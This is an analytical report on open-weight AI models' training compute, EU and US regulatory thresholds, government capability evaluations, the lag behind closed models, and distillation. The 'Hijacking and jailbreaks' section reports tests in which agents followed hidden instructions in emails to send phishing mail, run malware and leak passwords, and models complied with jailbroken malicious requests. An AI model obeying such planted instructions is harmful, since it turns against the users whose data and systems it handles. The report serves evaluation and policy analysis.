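Kimi K2 took slightly less compute than V3, based on the figures in Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has fewer active parameters than V3, but Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text, so its training compute is about 45% higher. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the pre-trained model scores a little higher than V3's on the general-knowledge test MMLU (87.8% vs. 87.2%) and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions (44.1% vs. 41.5%). Alibaba gives no comparable token count for Qwen3.5. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model that includes compute estimates for its rivals, uses Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens instead, which would put the largest open Qwen3.5 at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

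To make K2.5, Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Under the EU guidelines, the compute for this training is added to K2's original total. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, excludes the output layer from the 40 billion active parameters it reports in *GLM-5* (2026). Including that layer would raise the model's training compute by about 2%, to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from later training, according to Z.ai statements cited by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

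Developers outside China have also trained competitive models with little compute. The South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom used about half as much for A.X K2 as DeepSeek used for V3. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom reports gains of more than 30 percentage points over its previous model on some benchmarks. It attributes them to better data, since A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters that would have needed 72 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold. The model is unrelated to Kimi K2. In its developers' tests, it ranked first or second among five recent open-weight models on most agent and coding benchmarks, which measure how well a model does long tasks with software tools.

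#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the EU threshold

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 3% below the threshold. Even if DeepSeek rounded both figures down as far as possible, the result would be 9.95 × 10^24, still below the threshold. But the formula omits the attention computation that relates tokens to one another, which made up about 2% of pre-training compute for the mixture-of-experts model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The same share would bring V4 Pro to 9.9 × 10^24, though its attention design is different, so the real share may be too.

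Later training would then need to add only another 1%, or 10^23 FLOP, which is the upper estimate for the whole R1 programme. V4's later training was more elaborate than R1's. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. It isn't clear how much of the specialist models' training counts, since the EU guidelines leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation.

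The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so DeepSeek could in good faith report total training compute on either side of the threshold. If it reports a total above the threshold, V4 Pro loses its open-source exemption and comes under the systemic-risk duties.

DeepSeek's next model makes the threshold look even more arbitrary. V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. Using the higher number for all of training gives an estimate of 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of V4 Pro's total. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that the new base model is about as good as V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5% to 10% better on held-out evaluations. V4.1-Flash came five months after V4 Pro and is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which V4 Pro may narrowly exceed.

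#### Kimi K3 and Ergo

Moonshot increased its compute instead. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. NVIDIA's page for the model, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists the size of the training data as undisclosed. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, it would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. But a much larger model is normally trained on more text. With the 28.5 to 45 trillion tokens that Z.ai and DeepSeek used in 2026, K3 would have used between 1.8 and 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. Reaching the state threshold would have taken 160 trillion tokens, more than three times the largest count in the table.

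K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot says it used substantially more reinforcement learning compute than before, across hundreds of kinds of task, but it has not given a figure (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On the same assumptions about K3, the further training would have had to use 2.5 to 5 times as much compute as pre-training for the total to reach 10^26 FLOP.

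No reliable parameter and token counts are known for Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, so its training compute can't be estimated even roughly. If it were trained on 45 trillion tokens, it would pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP with about 37 billion active parameters and the state threshold of 10^26 FLOP with about 370 billion. A mixture-of-experts model as large as the Chinese ones, trained on that many tokens, could therefore be above or below the EU threshold but would be below the state threshold.

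### US government tests

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so outside tests are better evidence of whether these models rival the leading closed ones. The most detailed tests come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The closed models it uses for comparison are probably above the EU threshold, but estimates of their training compute are mostly guesswork. Among earlier models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1.

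#### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

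Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length before answering. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
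| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 easily in mathematics and by five points in science, but trailed it by 7 to 16 points on the other three tests. It trailed GPT-5 on all five tests. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

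CAISI's score for R1 on SWE-bench Verified is about half the 49.2% that DeepSeek reported. CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it attributes this to differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the number of tokens allowed. Scores from different tables are therefore not comparable, even for the same test.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

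CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. This table combines scores from both evaluations, rounded to whole percentages. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
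|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing working attacks) | 21 | – | – | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 32 | 46 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 44 | 60 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75 | 74 | 79 | 81 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | – | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| FrontierScience | 75 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 83 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
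| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98 | 96 | 94 | 99 | 95 |

CAISI combines such scores with a method that psychologists use for exams. It gives each model a level of ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that:

probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI measures the lag by finding the American model closest in ability, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5, then eight months old.

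The lag comes mostly from three tests. V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 in mathematics, science and SWE-bench Verified, but 33 to 39 points behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used aren't public, so developers can't easily train on them. DeepSeek left all three tests out of its own report, and on the benchmarks it did choose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had fixed its set of tests before it saw any results, which makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's. (Its figure for V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles is an extrapolation from a sample of them.)

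Z.ai had made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it well behind even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall it matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed it to evaluate Chinese models, and when the first results came out, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". But its tables include the tests on which Chinese models did well, and British testers later found similar lags in cybersecurity.

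#### Hijacking and jailbreaks

In 2025, CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse the models. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

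A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did much better. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted an automated search for new ones longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. It refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building working attacks on a browser component and didn't describe the purpose as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

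CAISI calls its misuse results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound because they measure only what a user can get by prompting, without altering the downloaded model.

Kimi K3 had no effective safeguards of this kind in the tests that CAISI ran with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It helped with attacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2 but well below a leading American model's 76.2%. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it also did significantly worse than the newest closed models at attacking a simulated company network. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability. None of the laws with compute thresholds required Moonshot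 to do this for a model below 10^26 FLOP, though the EU's systemic-risk duties would call for some such measure if K3 is above 10^25.

### How far behind the closed models they are

Evaluators usually express the gap as the time between the release of an open model and that of the first closed model to perform as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in general capability and Ergo 177 days behind.

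On 16 October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Earlier in the year, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The gap in AISI's tests was six to ten months through most of 2025.

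| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models in October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
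| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Ergo | General capability | About 6 months |

Part of the difference between three months and six or seven is timing. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after Epoch AI's report, so the report couldn't have included it. Adding it might not have changed the result much, because Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills.

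Open-weight models also seem to fall further behind when a task has many steps, at least in hacking. AISI used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, on which GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. In a longer AISI exercise called The Last Ones, a model must chain many of these skills to break into a simulated network. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4.1-Flash shows a similar weakness. DeepSeek considers it level with closed models on most benchmarks, but not on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has long tasks that require expert scientific knowledge.

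Old tests can completely hide a gap between models. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both score above 95% on competition mathematics, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that measuring all models with a single set is a mistake. An average that includes many nearly solved tests will make open models look closer to closed ones than an average of hard new tests would.

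The same lag in months can also mean different-sized differences in ability. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Closed models had improved in the meantime, and at that pace a three-month lag can mean a large gap in ability. AISI also warns that its figures don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

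Developers' announcements should carry less weight than any of these measurements. In August 2026, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Two months later, Epoch AI still measured a gap of at least six months across the field.

Open-weight models mainly rival closed models from three to eight months earlier. The three-month figure is for K3.1 Pro, which is probably above the EU threshold. For models below the threshold, CAISI's tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are better evidence, and they suggest a lag of six to eight months in general capability. Because the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities moves over time, a model that equals last winter's best may not meet it, even though it can do everything that made last winter's models a concern.

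### How developers with less compute keep up

Most developers of these models have far less compute than their American competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI identifies three ways such companies can stay only months behind: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods, or training on the outputs of stronger models.

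Copying and learning from outputs both depend on someone else being ahead, so these companies could overtake only by inventing better methods. Catching up may still help, since a company that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead. But none of the three approaches narrows the gap if richer companies benefit equally. For example, if a new algorithm halves the compute everyone needs, a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival keeps that advantage.

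#### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute gives developers a reason to look for savings. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and group-based reinforcement learning as examples. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. Moonshot's president has said the company turned to research and efficiency because it lacked compute, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

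Epoch AI nevertheless expects the richer companies to innovate faster. Most of an AI developer's compute goes into experiments, many of which test whether an idea still works at a larger scale, so companies with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions also improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Richer companies can pay researchers more, too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The record fits this argument, since Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models.

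Kimi K3 is some evidence on the other side. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that a given amount of compute goes about 2.5 times as far. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains where the gain came from. In three-quarters of K3's layers, a fixed-size running summary replaces the step that compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Each layer can also retrieve the results of much earlier layers directly, without passing them through the layers in between. The model has 896 experts but uses only 16 per token, and a new balancing method spreads the work evenly across chips. The gain is impressive for one year, but offsetting a tenfold disadvantage would take two and a half such gains, even if competitors made no progress.

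#### Copying methods

Ideas spread as researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and sometimes developers can reproduce a result knowing only that it is possible. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers produced reasoning models within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months. Their system scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, and used perhaps half the training compute.

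Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. An imitator first has to work out which details matter, and a new training run may then take three months, during which the leaders advance further. Z.ai and MiniMax still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

Open-weight developers routinely and quickly copy one another's methods. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that DeepSeek developed. K3 uses the memory-saving attention from DeepSeek-V2 and Moonshot's improved version of V3's approach to balancing experts. Moonshot has also published software that anyone can use to run its new attention layers. This sharing helps the poorer developers avoid repeating one another's experiments. It also helps OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can read the published reports while keeping their own methods secret.

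#### Learning from rivals' outputs

A developer can also pay for access to a stronger model, collect its answers and train on them, which is called distillation. Epoch AI finds this the most convincing explanation of how poorer developers keep up, because it mostly helps those who are behind. On patchy evidence, Epoch AI estimates that distillation allows broadly similar performance with several times less compute. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

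Distillation requires little data compared with pre-training. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass R1's reasoning skills on to other models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers for distillation. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, if its alleged 10 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each.

But the resulting models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially in recalling facts. Their developers still need to do their own reinforcement learning to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task. The leading developers can also restrict access to their best models. The Decoder suggests this may be one reason for K3's weak hacking scores, since a model can't be trained on answers that its rivals' safeguards withhold.

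By the autumn of 2026, American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers had released no notable flagship for about two months. Some observers took this as proof that the Chinese developers had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, sees it as a direct counterexample and cites Moonshot's position that K3's advance came from its architecture. However, K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, which Moonshot had finished before the defences tightened, so it retained whatever K3 had learned from other companies' models. This weakens the counterexample, but the release does show that Moonshot could make large further gains through reinforcement learning.

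Epoch AI concludes that the three methods together probably can't offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. It attributes the fairly steady lag of Chinese and open-weight models to a similarly steady compute gap. Moonshot seems to see its own position in a similar way. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open developers had relied too heavily on later training while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless pre-training caught up. Moonshot more than tripled its models' active parameters between K2 and K3, which almost certainly took them over the EU threshold.

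## Small reasoning models and models trained on a larger model's outputs

Companies that train models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP also release small ones that are probably below it. OpenAI sells "mini" versions of its reasoning models, and in August 2025 it released two small open-weight models. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's outputs. Models trained this way get part of their ability from the larger model, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count its training compute too.

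### OpenAI's mini models

OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, o3-mini in January 2025 and o4-mini in April 2025. Epoch AI judges that all three are likely below 10^25 FLOP because they are small, and that o1 and o3 are above it. These judgements are rough because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the models' sizes. Epoch AI often infers undisclosed compute from benchmark scores, but not for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computation while answering.

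The paper *DeepSeek-R1* includes scores for o1-mini. They are percentages, except for the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1-mini | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 759 | 1820 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 60.0 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.8 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
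| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 91.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 7.0 | 47.0 |

Epoch AI's low-precision estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, o1-mini used at most about a quarter as much, and still easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics and contest programming. But it answered only 7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, less than a fifth of GPT-4o's share, because long reasoning helps a model work out an answer but can't supply a fact the model never stored.

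Later mini models came closer to the large ones. On MMMLU, a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, OpenAI measured 80.7% for o3-mini, 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3.

Epoch AI made its judgements in 2025, and no comparable estimates are known for the small closed models of 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a good current example among models with published figures. It roughly matches V4 Pro with less than half the training compute.

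### gpt-oss-120b's training compute

OpenAI disclosed much more about gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, that gives:

(2.1 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little less than V3's total and under a third of the EU threshold. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the threshold.

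The true figure is probably lower than 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so using that much compute would take about 97 trillion training tokens. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions" of tokens. If it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, the formula gives 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. This would mean the chips ran at 15% utilisation, the bottom of the range Epoch AI assumes for pre-training. The chip-hours may also include reinforcement learning, which runs chips at lower utilisation. A range of 1 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP seems reasonable.

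Users can set the model to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much it writes before answering. The table shows the model's scores without tools, as reported by OpenAI, next to o1's.

| Test | Low effort | Medium | High | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.3 | 80.4 | 95.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | 1595 | 2205 | 2463 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 48.9 |
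| MMLU | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 91.8 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 24.0 | 34.2 | 44.4 | 61.7 |

At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b beats o1 on four of the six tests. It was released eight months after o1 and trained with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Going from low to high effort mostly improves gpt-oss-120b's results in mathematics and programming, and hardly improves its general knowledge. No law with a compute threshold counts the computation a model does while answering users.

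OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b surpassed o3-mini and came close to o4-mini on its main tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. On the multilingual test it scored 81.3%, four points below o4-mini, with a gap of about three points in French and nine in Swahili. On HealthBench, a test of realistic medical conversations, it clearly beat o4-mini and nearly matched o3. These are OpenAI's own results. The US government's testers at CAISI measured much lower scores for gpt-oss, including 71% on GPQA and 43% on SWE-bench Verified.

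The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train. Assuming 40% utilisation, its training used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI reports that it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the same score DeepSeek reported for R1 seven months earlier.

OpenAI also fine-tuned a private copy of gpt-oss-120b to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to test how dangerous other people could make the model. Its safety advisers concluded that even this copy didn't reach the company's "High" capability level in either area. Existing open models came close to the copy's performance on most of the biology tests.

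### The models DeepSeek distilled from R1

To distil R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected to train R1. About half the examples are mathematics problems and a quarter are programming tasks. A student model learns to predict each example token by token, including the steps where the teacher checks its work or changes approach, so it learns how to work through problems as well as the answers.

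The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek's team made two or three passes over them and did no reinforcement learning on the students. With three passes, the largest student needed:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.29 × 10^10) ≈ 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The table gives the same calculation for all six students, with their scores and those of o1-mini and R1.

| Model | Fine-tuning compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
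|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.2 × 10^20 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B student | 5.4 × 10^20 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B student | 6.2 × 10^20 | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B student | 1.1 × 10^21 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B student | 2.5 × 10^21 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B student | 5.4 × 10^21 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
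| o1-mini | – | 63.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The 32-billion-parameter student beat o1-mini on every test here except Codeforces. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o in competition mathematics, though it was far worse at science.

The fine-tuning took little compute because the students' original developers had already done the pre-training, which takes far more. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so distillation added less than 0.1%. The Llama student has a tenth of R1's parameters but uses all of them on every token, so its total training compute is nearly twice R1's.

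DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. DeepSeek concluded that distillation works better for small models, but that advancing beyond human intelligence may require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

Better data can bring a student closer to R1. In *DeepDistill* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter model trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, almost equal to R1, but trailed it by six points on GPQA. But small differences in these scores mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested DeepSeek's smallest student with 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices a model makes when generating answers. The student's average AIME 2024 score ranged from 18.3%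 to 36.7% depending on the seed. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 66.0% with one seed and 76.2% with another.

### Whether the larger model's compute counts

Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters, using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text, and the company keeps the best quarter. It then trains a new model with 20 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the text it kept.

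| Computation | FLOP | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the small model | 2.4 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the text, including what the company discards | 8 × 10^23 | Counts | Unclear |
| Training the large model | 3 × 10^26 | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Small model's total | | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.4 or 3.2 × 10^24 |

The small model is below both thresholds. If the large model's training counted, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above both.

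SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. Besides the compute for a model's original training run, it counts only the compute used to modify an earlier model. A new model trained on a larger model's outputs is hard to describe as a modification of the larger model, so the larger model's training compute probably doesn't count toward the new model's total.

The result changes if the small model starts from the large one's parameters, for example because the company cut the large network down and continued training it. The European Commission requires providers to include the compute used to produce any weights they merge or start from. SB 53's wording suggests the same rule, since such a model is a modified version of an earlier one. For the Llama student, Meta's pre-training therefore counts under the guidelines, but R1's training doesn't.

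Generating the training examples adds little compute. DeepSeek used 5,000 H800 GPU-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, which is at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, or 0.2% of the EU threshold.

The EU position is less certain for companies that distil their own models. The guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, and they mention distillation as a technique that makes models hard to tell apart. A small model with its own large pre-training run looks like a new model, but if the Commission considered it a later version of the teacher, it would share the teacher's systemic-risk status regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

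DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines differently. It advises that distilled and quantised versions, the latter of which store the model's parameters with less precision, must take into account the compute of the original model. This makes sense for a quantised model, which is the original in compressed form. For a distilled model, it conflicts with the guidelines' annex, which expressly exempts the compute used to train parent models. The annex is the better authority, although the Commission notes that its list of exemptions may change.

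Published compute figures can also leave out work that the guidelines count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which is at most 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The figure excludes discarded runs and the computation used for translation. The guidelines count the translation work if the translations became private training data. They also count the training of the existing model the developers built on, which the listed hours don't include.

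### The distillation clause New York removed

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

$5 million pays for about 3 × 10^24 operations at V3's average speed per chip and the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for V3. The clause therefore set a threshold for distilled models at about one-thirtieth of the general 10^26, though the number of operations would have risen as computing became cheaper. In the example above, training the small model would cost about $4 million, and writing the text would bring the total to about $5.4 million. The original act would have covered the model only if the cost of writing the text counted.

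Under the amended act, the large model is a frontier model but the small one isn't. Models trained on R1's outputs would have been outside both versions of the act because R1 itself was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Proposals for counting fine-tuning and reused models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends changes to how regulators count fine-tuning and models built from other models. It covers the EU Act and the since-revoked US federal order, and was written before California passed SB 53.

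For the United States, they would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one step or several. The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its training compute. They consider a 2% drop in error the smallest improvement that is statistically clear, and the formula gives the compute needed for it:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

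The extra compute is therefore 14.4% before rounding up. A minimum would spare regulators from tracking a lot of minor work. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, and Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU guidelines set such a minimum for a developer's work on its own model, since the EU's one-third rule applies only to work by others. For V3, 15% would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under half the one-third limit.

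R1 shows the weakness of deriving the minimum from a pre-training formula. Its second stage used at most about 3% of V3's compute, yet R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME 2024. Counting that 3% would hardly change the total, so no rule about which operations to include would capture the improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some fine-tuning methods greatly improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute. Discussing the EU's one-third rule, DLA Piper similarly reports having seen fine-tuning with far less compute materially change what a model can do.

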